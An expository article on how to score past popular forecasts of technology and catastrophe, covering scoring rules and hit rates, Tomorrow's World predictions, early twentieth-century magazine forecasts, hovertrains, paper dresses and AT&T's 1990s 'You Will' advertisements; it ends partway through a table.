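# How well past popular forecasts of technology and catastrophe fared

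## What a popular forecast is and how it can be scored

A popular forecast is a claim about the future made to the general public through television, the press, books, advertising or preaching. Many concern technology, such as what homes will contain, how people will travel and what computers will do. Others concern catastrophe, from famine to the end of the world. A good number gave dates that have now passed, so anyone can check them against what happened.

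Two people can compare the same forecast with the same events and disagree about whether it came true. In 2002 Bill Gates of Microsoft told a trade show that within five years the tablet PC would be the most popular form of PC sold in America. The columnist David Pogue included this in *Use It Better*, Scientific American's collection of the worst technology predictions. A similar article in ANZ Bluenotes (2017), an Australian bank's magazine, gives Gates some credit because, in its writer's view, Apple's iPad eventually proved him right. The verdicts differ because that writer accepted a rival's product and a later date, while Pogue judged the forecast by the Windows machine that Microsoft was selling.

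### Predictions, scenarios, advertisements and warnings

A dated prediction states that something will happen by a certain time. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, wrote in 1995 that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. It did not, and Metcalfe later put the column through a blender and drank it in front of a conference. Few dated predictions are that easy to score. One from 1964 was that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that its score depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

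A scenario describes one way in which events could unfold. The UN's climate panel, in a 2014 glossary that the Openmod Initiative reproduces, states that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". An author can therefore disown a scenario that fails and take credit for one that comes close. Readers can also mistake a scenario for a forecast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has superhuman AI arriving in 2027, and several newspapers reported this as a confident prediction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* states that 2027 was only the team's modal year, the single most likely one. Their median, the date by which they gave superhuman AI a 50% chance of arriving, was later. The lead author's median had already moved to 2028 by publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, where a co-author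 admits that the team kept the old year partly because it would have been "annoying to change".

A person who names a date in an advertisement has something to sell, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether that person believes it. The dates also change, as AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) shows for the air taxi, a small electric aircraft that takes off vertically. Uber's air-taxi division expected to start services in 2023. Joby Aviation, which bought the division in 2021, aimed for 2024, and manufacturers later named 2025 and then 2026. By December 2026 nobody had bought a ticket. People tend to forget the old date once a new one is announced, unless somebody keeps a record.

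A warning is a forecast of harm, usually with a call to prevent it. If people respond and prevent the harm, the warning was a self-defeating forecast, and it looks the same as a warning that never had any basis. Telling them apart requires a judgment about what would have happened had nobody acted. Some forecasters also warn too often on purpose. *Forecast verification*, a reference website that meteorologists maintain, gives the example of fog at airports, where the consequences of missing an event can be serious enough that many false alarms may be acceptable.

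### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | The time between making a forecast and the date it is about | A 1980 forecast about 2010 has a horizon of 30 years |
| Scoring rule | The rule that decides what counts as true | "The device must be on sale, at most three years late" |
| Hit rate | The share of checkable forecasts that came true under a stated scoring rule | Six of ten checkable forecasts came true: 60% |
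| Miss | An important development that forecasters did not mention | A 1980 article on the home of 2010 leaves out the internet |
| False alarm | A forecast of harm that did not come about, whether because it was unfounded or because people acted on it | A town evacuates and the flood never arrives |
| Baseline | A simple rival forecast against which to measure skill | "Tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's" |
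| Calibration | The match between stated confidence and results | Rain falls on 70 of the 100 days given a 70% chance of it |
| Reference class | The set of past cases to which one compares a new case | Fifty earlier bridges, for someone judging a new bridge's budget |
| Base rate | How often an outcome occurred in the reference class | Thirty of the fifty bridges ran over budget: 60% |
| Selection effect | A distortion that arises because only some cases are remembered, recorded or survivable | Friends retell a psychic's one good guess and forget the other 99 |

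Meteorologists use some of these words differently. The "hit rate" is the share of *events* that were forecast, and the "success ratio" is the share of *forecasts* that came true. They can compute both because they can record whether it rained each day. Nobody has a complete list of the important developments of the past fifty years, so a popular forecaster's score rarely counts misses, such as a magazine's failure to forecast the internet.

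### Flying cars by 2010

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), the engineer Carie Mullins checked several hundred old forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Mullins uses flying cars to show how much a forecast's score depends on its wording. Under the paper's rules, a forecast that flying cars would *exist* by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be *commonplace* by then did not.

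The first version, that flying cars will exist, had already come true by 1949, when the American designer Moulton Taylor's Aerocar first flew. It had folding wings and could drive on roads, and Taylor's company built six. Anyone who predicted after 1949 that flying cars would exist was predicting something that already existed. Serious forecasts can do this too. A 1964 study expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, though the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins reports that when the researchers evaluating the forecasts found cases like this, they supposed that they were misreading the forecast.

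The second version was still false at the end of 2026. Quartz (2026) reported in April that the Chinese carmaker Xpeng had more than 7,000 orders for its flying car, with the first deliveries due late in the year and full-scale production in 2027. A few thousand orders do not make flying cars commonplace, but they might satisfy someone who had predicted only that flying cars would be "on the market". Most arguments about popular forecasts concern this stage between the first prototype and widespread ownership.

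Scoring a forecast of flying cars also depends on what counts as a flying car. Klein Vision's AirCar drives on roads, unfolds its wings and needs a runway. The head of Alef Aeronautics, a rival working on vertical take-off, told Fortune (2025) that having to start from an airport makes the commute longer, which defeats the purpose. Electrek (2026) remarks that companies "love to call" personal electric aircraft flying cars. A scorer who accepts the maker's label could count an old forecast as correct because of how a product is marketed.

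A scorer therefore has to settle what words mean before looking at any results. Mullins drew up a lexicon in which "soon" means one to five years, "likely" counts as "will happen", and a statement that something "may" happen is not a forecast. Even so, 41% of the 435 forecasts the team could check needed at least moderate interpretation. Most of those came from government bodies and research organisations, and Open Philanthropy had picked the documents partly for their rigour. Forecasts written for a television audience presumably need more interpretation.

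### Ten forecasts, four hit rates

Suppose a magazine in 1980 printed ten forecasts, each stating that a certain device would be in ordinary use by 1990, 2000 or 2010. The devices and dates below are invented. Under the strict rule, the device must be in ordinary use by the due year. The looser date rule allows a delay of up to 30% of the time between the forecast and its due year, which is three, six or nine years. This margin is borrowed from Mullins, who also applies it to events that come early. The looser wording rule keeps the due year but requires only that one working device exist by then.

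| Forecast | Due | Due, with delay | First device | Ordinary use | Strict | Looser date | Looser wording | Both looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1990 | 1993 | 1983 | 1989 | hit | hit | hit | hit |
| 2 | 1990 | 1993 | 1985 | 1992 | – | hit | hit | hit |
| 3 | 1990 | 1993 | 1992 | 2004 | – | – | – | hit |
| 4 | 2000 | 2006 | 1988 | 1998 | hit | hit | hit | hit |
| 5 | 2000 | 2006 | 1991 | 2005 | – | hit | hit | hit |
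| 6 | 2000 | 2006 | 1994 | not yet | – | – | hit | hit |
| 7 | 2000 | 2006 | 2004 | not yet | – | – | – | hit |
| 8 | 2010 | 2019 | 1999 | 2017 | – | hit | hit | hit |
| 9 | 2010 | 2019 | 2003 | not yet | – | – | hit | hit |
| 10 | 2010 | 2019 | not yet | not yet | – | – | – | – |
| Hit rate | | | | | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The magazine scores 20% or 90% on the same facts, depending on the scoring rule, so an admirer and a critic could publish different tables that are both honest. Since the magazine wrote "in ordinary use", the strict rule's wording is the fair one here. How much delay to allow is a matter of judgment, and the main safeguard is to set the limit before seeing whom it favors.

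Loosening the date also raises the hit rate of people who know nothing. Mullins calculated how an uninformed guesser would do if an event were equally likely to fall in any year of a 59-year span. A guess that has to name the exact year succeeds about 1.7% of the time. With the 30% margin on either side of the date, a ten-year forecast has a seven-year window and a 12% chance, while a thirty-year forecast has a nineteen-year window and a 32% chance. Averaged over all horizons, the guesser is right 21% of the time, or 60% if the margin is as long as the horizon. So a hit rate of 50% could be impressive or worse than guessing, depending on the scoring rule. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, does not find this guesser a convincing yardstick, and real events are certainly not spread evenly over 59 years, but a wider margin still makes an uninformed guess more likely to count as correct.

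### Why a hit rate does not measure skill

A forecaster can be right every time by predicting only what is nearly certain. Muehlhauser's example is a forecast that world population will exceed five billion in ten years. A writer who makes ten such forecasts (more people, more cars, cheaper computers) can score 100%. The baseline "present trends continue" would also score 100%, so the writer has added nothing to it.

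Weather forecasters learned this in the nineteenth century. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the full count:

| | Tornado came | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
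| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. A critic replied that a person who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Yet Finley clearly had some ability to predict tornadoes. They occurred in 1.8% of all cases and in 28% of the cases for which he forecast one, about fifteen times as often. The critic's rule is more accurate but would never have warned anyone of a tornado.

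The same reasoning can show that a bold forecaster with a poor score did well. The magazine scored 20% under the strict rule, but suppose well-informed people in 1980 would have given each device a one-in-twenty chance of reaching ordinary use on time. Ten picks at those odds would produce half a hit on average, and the magazine got two. A manufacturer could have learned more from that list, even with its eight misses, than from ten safe predictions that all came true. A single short list is weak evidence of skill, however. If the ten outcomes are independent, luck alone would produce two or more hits about one time in twelve.

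Forecasts are easier to score when they come with a stated confidence, but popular forecasters seldom give one. If two of the ten devices succeeded, a person who had given each a 20% chance was well calibrated, while one who had called all ten certain was badly overconfident. Calibration is only part of skill, because a forecast can be perfectly calibrated but uninformative, like always giving a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads (Muehlhauser's example again).

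### Why lists of famous blunders mislead

Pogue's collection of failed forecasts includes one of his own, a 2006 prediction that Apple would probably never bring out a mobile phone. He chose the entries because they failed, and nobody counted the forecasts that did not make the list, so the collection cannot be used to calculate a hit rate. Out of a thousand expert forecasts, an editor would have a hundred failures to choose from if 90% came true and nine hundred if only 10% did, but might well print the same twenty in both cases.

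The choice of examples also shapes the lesson readers draw. Pogue's opening entries all express doubt about technologies that later succeeded, such as the telephone, television and communications satellites, which suggests that experts are too sceptical. A list of forecasts about moon holidays would suggest the opposite. According to ANZ Bluenotes, the audience at a 1985 space conference heard that tourists would be flying into space within fifteen years. Some of the best-known blunders may never have happened. There is no evidence that Gates said 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody, as Scientific American acknowledges, or that the American patent commissioner Charles Duell declared in 1899 that everything had already been invented. Lists of uncanny successes have the same faults. Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting, on both sides, rest on handpicked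 examples.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Several kinds of study provide better evidence. A close reading of one programme or magazine issue shows what the public heard and can reveal failed forecasts, but the result depends partly on which one is chosen. A scorecard of everything one futurist predicted makes it possible to calculate a success rate, but the rate depends heavily on who did the grading and is weak evidence about other futurists. Statistical studies pool hundreds of forecasts and can compare them by subject, method and time horizon. However, those forecasts are mostly official and technical, and without a randomised design the studies cannot establish why one group of forecasts did better than another.

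Wagers fix the scoring rule and the date in advance and make errors expensive, though luck can decide a single bet. Field studies of believers record what people do when a predicted date passes. They help explain why failed forecasts survive but are of little use for estimating how often forecasts fail. Probabilities recorded in advance allow a direct test of calibration and, where a baseline is available, of skill. Most of them cover short periods. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, the typical question Muehlhauser describes had a horizon of one to six months, while popular forecasts usually cover decades.

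## What television and magazines predicted about daily life

*Tomorrow's World*, a BBC television programme about new technology, ran from 1965 to 2003. In a 1995 episode, its presenters predicted what life would be like in 2025. The BBC's *30 years ago Tomorrow's World predicted 2025* reviews the episode with two futurists, Tom Cheesewright and Tracey Follows, and assesses most of the segments but gives no overall score.

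### Tomorrow's World on 2025

The internet segment was the gloomiest. By 2000 banks and "business barons" would control the internet and restrict access. Hacks and viruses would follow, then riots in 2005. In space, companies would mine asteroids for precious metals, orbiting debris would kill an astronaut, and engineers would slow the remaining debris with a gigantic foam gel. By 2004 a law would require British hospitals to publish their surgeons' success rates, and the best surgeons would be in too much demand to travel. They would instead put on special gloves and operate on a hologram of the patient, while a robot at the bedside copied their movements.

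In another scene, a woman's head floated out of a speaker to tell a man that a year had passed since his holiday at "Indo Disney". She suggested a 40-minute shuttle to Bangalore. A customer at a bank with no human staff withdrew 100 "Euro marks" after a scanner read the chip in her arm. Monty Don, now better known for gardening programmes, predicted that genetic engineering and multi-storey farms would let Britain restore its woodlands, and that brown bears would return to them. The presenters also expected electric cars to fail and self-driving cars to fill the roads. According to LADbible (2025), an entertainment site, they predicted that these cars would use sensors to keep their distance on automated highways, and that London would have a ten-lane motorway.

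In the table below, a strict hit means the predicted thing was in ordinary use, or the event had happened, by the end of 2025. A loose hit requires only one working example or a different device that does the same job.

| Forecast | By the end of 2025 | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riots over a bank-run internet | The internet stayed mostly open, and there were no riots | – | – |
| Asteroid mining | No such industry | – | – |
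| Foam gel for space junk | The junk is a serious problem, but there is no gel | – | – |
| Surgeons operating remotely through robots | Robots help in surgery, usually with the surgeon nearby | – | hit |
| Talking holographic head | Smart speakers talk, without the head | – | hit |
| 40-minute shuttle to Bangalore | Nothing close | – | – |
| Bank chip in the arm | A few people pay this way; far more use a fingerprint or their face | – | hit |
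| Roads full of self-driving cars | They exist but are not common | – | hit |
| Failure of electric cars | Carmakers sell millions a year | – | – |
| Brown bears back in British woods | No wild bears | – | – |
| Total | | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

A more lenient scorer could reach a score of six by splitting the segments, since hackers have caused a lot of misery and space junk is an acute problem. Vivienne Parry, who presented the medical segment and now works with Genomics England, points out that some of the predictions about genome sequencing, which are not in the table, have also come true.

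The strict score of zero comes partly from how television tells stories. Each scene combines several claims, so the surgery forecast counts as correct only if the law, the hologram, the gloves and the robot all arrive. But several of the misses are also wrong in substance. Don now calls his own part "utopian" and "naive". The presenters made the opposite mistake with the electric car and expected too little. Follows thinks the programme got a lot of the big ideas right but missed two of the biggest, the spread of large technology companies and social media.

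### The 1987 and 1989 films

Two earlier *Tomorrow's World* films have a better reputation. In one, from 1987, the presenter Howard Stableford appeared as "tomorrow's person", carrying smart cards and no keys, because pads at every door recognised his fingertips. A sensor under his tongue analysed his saliva and radioed the results to his tie, which changed colour if he was getting ill. His watch was also a telephone and television, and it connected by satellite to computers around the world. He wore a 3D television on his head and a suit that kept his temperature constant, and he carried a briefcase with a printer in it so that he could read what his watch received.

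RFID Journal's *Past Predictions of the Future's Present* (2022) calls the film surprisingly accurate. Al-Sibai, in *This 1987 Prediction of What Technology Would Be Like Today*, is a little less impressed, noting that biometric identification was already about a century old. Both judge the film by the present day, but Stableford ended by saying that somebody would be back in twenty years to see what had happened, which would be 2007. Of everything he carried, only the smart cards were in ordinary use by then. Apple's watch went on sale in 2015, which would be too late even with the 30% margin that Mullins allowed. The film predicted the direction of technology well but the timing poorly, and reviewers have mostly judged it on direction.

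The 1989 film showed the home of 2020, as the forecaster Christine MacNulty imagined it. Her claims, as Upworthy's *In 1989, the BBC predicted what homes would be like in 2020* quotes them, come to about eight:

- Music would play at a spoken command.
- Lights would switch themselves on and off as people moved between rooms.
- The heating would learn the family's routine.
- Heating bills would fall almost to zero.
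- Plugs would become pads that drew power from anywhere on a wall.
- Windows would turn into walls or screens.
- The visible clutter of technology would vanish.
- There would be enormous pressure to burn less fossil fuel.

The last prediction is a strict hit, and the music prediction more or less is too. The futurist Tamar Kasriel told Campbell (2022), in *News clip from 1989 shows what experts thought future homes would be*, that around a quarter of British households had a voice-controlled assistant. Self-switching lights and learning thermostats are easy to buy, but most homes don't have them, so they are only loose hits. That makes two strict hits out of eight, or four counted loosely. MacNulty said all of this would be "possible" by 2020, and by that standard the loose score is fairer.

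### Beyond 2000 and the films of the 1960s

Australia had a similar series, which began as *Towards 2000* in 1981, became *Beyond 2000* a few years later and ran, with a gap, until 1999. In The War Zone's *I Couldn’t Wait For The Future After Watching Beyond 2000*, Tyler Rogoway, who watched it as a child, remembers a lot of transport, including trains that float on magnets, along with virtual reality, robots and renewable energy. He calls the series "remarkably grounded", and its reporters did visit real experimental machines. Some of these machines took decades to reach customers and others never did. This account relies on one viewer's memory rather than a count of the show's predictions.

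Some prototypes on *Tomorrow's World* did not work. T3's *Future tech 10 Tomorrow's World moments* describes Sid, a pneumatic arm introduced in 1981 as the snooker champion of the year 2000, which missed an easy shot on live television. It also describes a Volkswagen that parked itself in 1990, many years before the public could buy a self-parking car.

American companies had been making films about the future since the 1950s, usually to sell something. David Pogue describes several in Scientific American's *What the 1960s Got Right—and Wrong—about Today's Tech* (2014). Monsanto, then a plastics company, sponsored a 1957 film of a house in which nearly everything was plastic, the dishwasher used ultrasound and the thermostat could add a scent of roses. The Bell telephone companies did better at the 1964–65 World's Fair by showing what they were about to sell. Their pager and push-button telephone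 both caught on, but a machine that dialled numbers from a card did not. On television, the newsreader Walter Cronkite showed computer-driven cars that hooked up to an electric rail, in an episode described in ACMI's *Autos autos everywhere*.

The most successful forecaster in Pogue's collection is the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who predicted in 1964 that within perhaps fifty years people would be in instant contact wherever they were, and that a man could run his business from Bali as well as from London. Pogue counts only one error, the prediction that people would stop commuting. This count is generous, because Clarke also talked of brain surgeons in Edinburgh operating on patients in New Zealand. Remote surgery exists, but hospitals do not work that way. However, Clarke said only that we "may" have such surgeons, which does not count as a forecast under Mullins's lexicon.

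### Two magazine articles, fifty years apart

In December 1900, John Elfreth Watkins published 28 forecasts for the year 2001 in the Ladies' Home Journal. He wrote that he had consulted the "wisest and most careful men" in American science. His four forecasts about communications were very accurate. He predicted that newspapers would print colour photographs of a battle in China an hour after it happened, and that audiences would watch distant events on screens, with sound. A husband in the middle of the Atlantic would speak to his wife in Chicago by wireless telephone, without an operator. He also predicted that opera would reach private homes by telephone, which is correct if radio counts.

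The other 24 predictions varied widely in accuracy. Watkins was right that motor vehicles would replace the horse, that refrigerated transport would bring summer fruit from the southern hemisphere in winter, and that doctors would see a heart beating inside the chest. He was wrong that the letters C, X and Q would disappear, that mosquitoes and flies would be practically extinct, that strawberries would be as large as apples, and that pneumatic tubes would deliver shopping to every home. He also expected that airships would not compete successfully with trains and ocean liners for passengers. The Saturday Evening Post (2011), for which Watkins also wrote, remarks that marvels like these seem obvious afterward, so a forecaster who was right gets little credit.

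Waldemar Kaempffert, the science editor of The New York Times, predicted daily life in the year 2000 in the February 1950 issue of Popular Mechanics. Amusing Planet's *Miracles You’ll See In The Next Fifty Years* (2010) reprints the article, which follows a family called the Dobsons. Jane Dobson cleans her living room with a hose, since the rugs and upholstery are waterproof and the floor has a drain. The family's plastic plates dissolve in superheated water. Their napkins are paper that looks like linen, and chemical factories turn discarded ones into sweets. They keep a helicopter on the roof, and commuters who don't own one fly to work in 200-seat buses. Sailors stop hurricanes by burning oil on the sea.

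Kaempffert also predicted an electronic oven that thawed a frozen steak in seconds, telephone calls with pictures, business meetings by television and a machine that sent a five-page letter in a minute. People in 2000 would have recognised the microwave oven, the video conference and the fax. He was also right that doctors would still be unable to cure cancer. He did not expect anyone to have gone round the moon by 2000, but three astronauts did so in 1968.

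He stuck to inventions "now being hatched in the laboratory". John Lienhard, an engineer at the University of Houston, objects that such a forecast can only extend what already exists, so it cannot allow for new inventions. That explains why the Dobsons' house lacks things such as a home computer, but it doesn't explain the hose, which needed no new invention. A 1944 American magazine article, which appears in Smithsonian Magazine's *Big things ahead but keep your shirt on*, had already advised readers not to believe anyone who offered a preview of the postwar world. It recalled an artist who had drawn the skyscraper of the future with a large hay and feed store in it.

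### Hovercraft, hovertrains and magnetic trains

One of Watkins's odder forecasts was a ship that would cross from New York to Liverpool in two days on runners like a sleigh's, with jets of air keeping a thin film between the runners and the water. Half a century later, the British engineer Christopher Cockerell started from much the same idea. Skates slide easily because friction melts the ice and the water lubricates them, and Cockerell wanted air to do this for a boat. Stuckey explains in *A cushioned ride over land and sea* that Cockerell blew air down and inwards from jets around the edge of the craft. This curtain of air seals in a cushion at higher pressure, which lifts the hull.

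In the late 1960s the television programme *Tomorrow's World* showed a one-person hovercraft for sports-car enthusiasts that was supposed to be "on sale in a month or two". Hunter (1998), in *Tomorrow's world today*, found that neither it nor the programme's flying bicycle had caught on. The British government's film unit, the Central Office of Information, promoted a similar future. Its film *Holiday Skimmer* (1969) presented the holiday of tomorrow as a trip across the Channel in a car-carrying hovercraft, with a tiny runabout called the Hoverhawk packed on board. Its *Levitation For Tomorrow's Railways* (1969) suggested that magnets might lift trains capable of 300 mph. Grimshaw (2025), in *Eric Laithwaite*, reports that Professor Laithwaite of Imperial College explained on the BBC's *Nationwide* in May 1971 how a linear motor could drive a full-sized train. A linear motor is in effect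 an ordinary electric motor unrolled flat, so that it pushes a vehicle along a track instead of turning a wheel.

Engineers built much of what television and magazines predicted. Hovercraft carried passengers across the Channel from 1966 and cars from 1968. The crossings ended in 2000 because, according to The Engineer's *This week in 1965*, hovercraft could not compete with ordinary ferries and the Channel Tunnel.

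The hovertrain made less progress. Cockerell imagined trains running on tracks above the roads at 250 to 300 mph, taking an hour from London to Paris and needing less capital than a motorway. A state-owned company, Tracked Hovercraft, began work in 1967. The minister Michael Heseltine told Parliament that by February 1973 it had spent about £5 million and reached 107 mph on a one-mile track near Cambridge (Hansard, 1973). The government cancelled the project that week. The day after Heseltine spoke, an MP asked whether it was worth losing everything "for the sake of another £4 million" (Hansard, 1973).

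There are three accounts of why the hovertrain failed. Stuckey attributes the cancellation to budget cuts. A parliamentary committee blamed the government's incompetent management of research. Catt, an inventor with a grievance of his own, quotes the committee with relish in *HMG and the CAM* (1974). *The Hovertrain Affair* (Modern Railways, 1973) points out that a hovertrain is not really a train. Operators could not easily couple the vehicles together at busy times or switch them between tracks, which ruled them out for city transport. Money and management may well explain why the project ended in 1973 rather than 1976. The third account is the most convincing explanation of why nobody else made hovertrains common either, including the French, who had built a full-size vehicle.

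The same writer thought a practical magnetic railway was probably at least twenty years away, which was, strictly speaking, too pessimistic. Central Office of Information's *Getting Around* (1975) soon promised a wheelless magnetic vehicle, and in the 1980s Birmingham Airport opened a shuttle that Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular A Very British Maglev* (2018) calls the world's first commercial maglev. The line was short and slow, and it lasted eleven years. Nobody else ran the same system, so spare parts became hard to find. The Long and Short's *Going off track* reports that buses replaced it, followed by a cable-hauled car on the old supports. A few magnetic lines run in East Asia today, including a very fast one to Shanghai's airport. Nearly all trains still have wheels, which let them use existing tracks, points and stations.

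### Paper dresses and fast fashion

Well before disposable clothes were on sale, the American press predicted that people would throw their clothes away instead of washing them. In October 1959 the comic strip *Closer Than We Think*, which ran in about 200 newspapers at its peak, showed women on a camping trip who bought paper clothes by the dozen and burned them on the campfire. According to Gizmodo, a Maryland newspaper announced two years later that disposable clothes had arrived and that the remaining problems were high prices and the public's dislike of waste.

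The fashion began as a sales promotion in 1966, when the Scott Paper Company offered a paper dress for $1.25 and two proofs of purchase from its tissues and paper towels. Manufacturers had developed the material, a rayon mesh between layers of cellulose, for things like hospital gowns. A cotton dress from Sears cost between $5 and $10, according to the Asheville Museum of History's *Waste Basket Boutique paper dresses were made in Asheville by Mars*, and Scott had received nearly half a million orders by the end of the year. Other firms quickly followed. British Movietone News' *Paper Dolls* (1967) showed cinema audiences paper evening dresses and beachwear for under a pound. Sports Illustrated asked in *Paper Capers* (1967) why anyone would pay $2 to dry-clean a tennis dress when a new paper one cost $3. A 1967 Tyne Tees Television report, now in the Yorkshire and North East Film Archives,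 assured viewers that only one dress had fallen apart during filming.

*The Answer to Laundry in Outer Space* (Knight, 2015) collects manufacturers' predictions about disposable clothing. Ronald Bard of Mars Manufacturing, the leading maker, said in 1966 that 75% of the nation would be wearing it in five years. The head of another firm said in 1967 that disposables would make up at least a quarter of the clothing industry, in dollars, by 1980. Neither prediction came close, and by 1969 hardly anyone was wearing paper. The Henry Ford's *Pulp Fashion* (2020), a museum account, puts total sales at over a million garments between 1966 and 1968. The true figure was probably higher, since Mars and Scott each reported about half a million in 1966 alone, but even several million would be very little in a country of 200 million people.

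Accounts differ on why the fad for paper dresses ended. Consumer Reports tested the dresses in 1966 and found sloppy seams, a skirt that tore where a handbag rubbed against it, and fabric that became dangerously flammable after getting wet and drying. Knight also describes buyers who were disappointed when the dresses wore out, and a growing hostility to waste. But Jonathan Walford, a fashion historian, argues in Collectors Weekly's *From Hospital Gowns to Paper Couture* (2017) that durability was not really the problem. Women told him that the dresses were stiff and scratchy, and men at parties spilled drinks on them deliberately. Many of the dresses in his collection survive because a woman bought two or three, wore one and left the others in a drawer.

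The main problem with paper clothing was the cost of sewing. In August 1966, while the craze was still growing, a Reader's Digest writer noted that the labor to sew paper at ten cents a yard cost as much as the labor to sew silk at ten dollars a yard. The writer doubted that paper would become everyday wear until a machine could cut and seal dozens of garments at once. In March 1970 The Press' *Disposable Clothing* reported from London that paper dresses had proved "too expensive to be truly disposable". Manufacturers there expected a breakthrough in bonding within two years and planned to try again after that. Paper did not become everyday wear then either, though hospitals went on using disposable gowns, hats and aprons.

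Gizmodo argues that clothes are now disposable, though people don't call them that, because exploited workers overseas make them so cheaply. By its figures, the cheapest paper dresses cost about $8 in today's money, while a chain-store T-shirt costs $5. A T-shirt is less clothing than a dress, but the comparison suggests how the forecast went wrong. The manufacturers were waiting for a machine to eliminate the cost of sewing. Instead, low wages reduced that cost for ordinary cloth, which is more comfortable than paper and survives a wash.

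Fast fashion fulfils the forecast only partly, at best. The forecasters were right that clothes would become cheap enough for many people to replace them without much thought, but wrong about the material and about the main attraction, which was an end to laundry. Bard's 75% is wrong under any scoring rule that takes account of what he was selling. A dislike of waste has not stopped people buying cheap clothes since, which casts doubt on the idea that it ended the paper dress.

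### Did communications forecasts really do better?

In *Technological predictions*, Dan Wang reviews a collection of forecasts that Popular Mechanics published between 1903 and 1970, and concludes that most of those from before 1950 came true and most of the later ones did not, except those about communications. Engineering was harder than the magazine's writers expected. They also overestimated the public's appetite for things like sawdust biscuits, and many of their ideas would not get past a modern regulator. Wang suspects the main problem was that they were counting on nuclear power to make energy extremely cheap.

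Wang admits that the source is a picture book, not a systematic sample. The early forecasts have also had decades longer to come true. Some of Wang's own examples are exceptions to the pattern of success before 1950. Scientists were promising food from coal and fat from petroleum in 1926, and chemists tried to make grass digestible in 1940. Watkins's forecasts of tubes and giant strawberries are earlier still. The chemist Irving Langmuir's 1950 proposal for trains in vacuum tubes, at up to 5,000 miles an hour, looks like a typical post-war failure, but the idea, which Smil (2025) traces back two hundred years in *The Hyperloop*, has failed in every period.

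There is stronger evidence that forecasters did better on communications than on everything else. Watkins's four successes, Kaempffert's video calls and Clarke's businessman in Bali fit this pattern. Exceptions include Bell's card dialler, Stableford's briefcase printer and the bankers' supernet. Some physical technologies also succeeded, including the car, the microwave oven and, contrary to the forecast, the electric car. Forecasters could also do well on communications and still miss the most important inventions. Wang notes that the magazine's writers did not foresee mobile phones, the internet or modern software.

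Cost is the best supported of the four explanations. It stopped the paper dress and counted against the hovertrain. Taste also matters, since it is all that keeps families from living in houses they can hose down. Energy is less convincing as a general explanation. In 1950 Kaempffert told readers that nuclear plants would be larger and much more expensive than ordinary ones, but he still predicted dissolving plates and rooftop helicopters. Cheap power might have helped the helicopter, but it would not have made paper dresses less scratchy or allowed hovertrains to change tracks.

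There is little direct evidence about regulation in these cases, and it affected communications too. When *Tomorrow's World* demonstrated a portable telephone, T3 recalls, the presenter warned that the Home Office would not release the necessary wavelengths to the public, though it later did. Communications infrastructure was also expensive. A 1994 item on the same programme, which Geeks Are Sexy's *When Today Was Tomorrow's World* describes, predicted video on demand and online shopping but explained that they depended on fibre cables, and that paying for the cables was a political question. One difference may be that a cable has thousands of uses, including some not yet thought of, while a hovertrain track can be used only by hovertrains.

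Part of the gap, though, comes from how people word their forecasts. Watkins wrote that "Man will See Around the World", and any device that shows distant events makes this true, whether it is a television or a telephone. His forecast of a ship on a film of air could be met only by that kind of ship. If he had written only that Americans would reach England within two days, he would have been right, because passenger aircraft, which he did not believe in, made this possible.

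## What the 1990s predicted about computers, the internet and personal devices

*Overhearing the Internet* (Wright, 1993) counted 173 stories mentioning the internet in major American newspapers between June and mid-August 1993, compared with 22 a year earlier. Forecasts soon followed, and *Forecasting the Internet* (Book, Frontani and colleagues, 2002) collected 244 made between 1993 and 1995, mostly from The New York Times, Wired and other popular publications, along with Nicholas Negroponte's book *Being Digital*.

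People who judge these forecasts often fail to separate four questions: whether the technology arrived, when it arrived, what form it took, and which company sold it. A forecast can be right about some of these and wrong about others, as was the case with a series of television commercials by the American telephone company AT&T.

### AT&T's "You Will" advertisements

In AT&T commercials that began in 1993, the actor Tom Selleck asked viewers whether they had ever done something then impossible or rare, such as sending a fax from the beach. He promised, "You will," and said that AT&T would bring it to them.

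Mitchell (2011), in *How Tom Selleck predicted the future of tech*, counted twelve predictions and found that all had come true, though not through the company named in the commercials, and that a phone booth in one of them looked silly. *With Innovation, You Will* counts fourteen technologies in a compilation of the same campaign and says the last arrived only in 2025, with a new model of Apple's earphones, presumably because they translate speech. The two counts may cover different commercials, but they also show how easily a generous reviewer can count a prediction as fulfilled.

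The table covers eighteen of the campaign's questions. A technology "came" if most Americans who wanted it could easily get it by the end of 2025. The years are approximate.

| "Have you ever…" | Came? | Common from about | Form it took | Main sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid a toll without slowing down | Yes | 2000 | A tag on the windscreen, with no card to swipe | Toll authorities |
| Bought concert tickets from a cash machine | Yes | 2000 | A website | Ticketmaster |
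| Crossed the country without asking directions | Yes | 2005 | As shown | Garmin, later Google |
| Renewed your driving licence at a cash machine | Yes | 2005 | A website | State governments |
| Tucked your baby in from a phone booth | Yes | 2010 | A phone or laptop | Skype, Apple |
| Sent a fax from the beach | Yes | 2010 | An email | Apple, Samsung |
| Borrowed a book from thousands of miles away | Yes | 2010 | An e-reader or phone | Amazon |
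| Watched the film you wanted when you wanted | Yes | 2010 | As shown | Netflix |
| Kept an eye on your home while away | Yes | 2015 | As shown | Amazon, Google |
| Had an assistant who lived in your computer | Yes | 2015 | As shown, more or less | Apple, Amazon |
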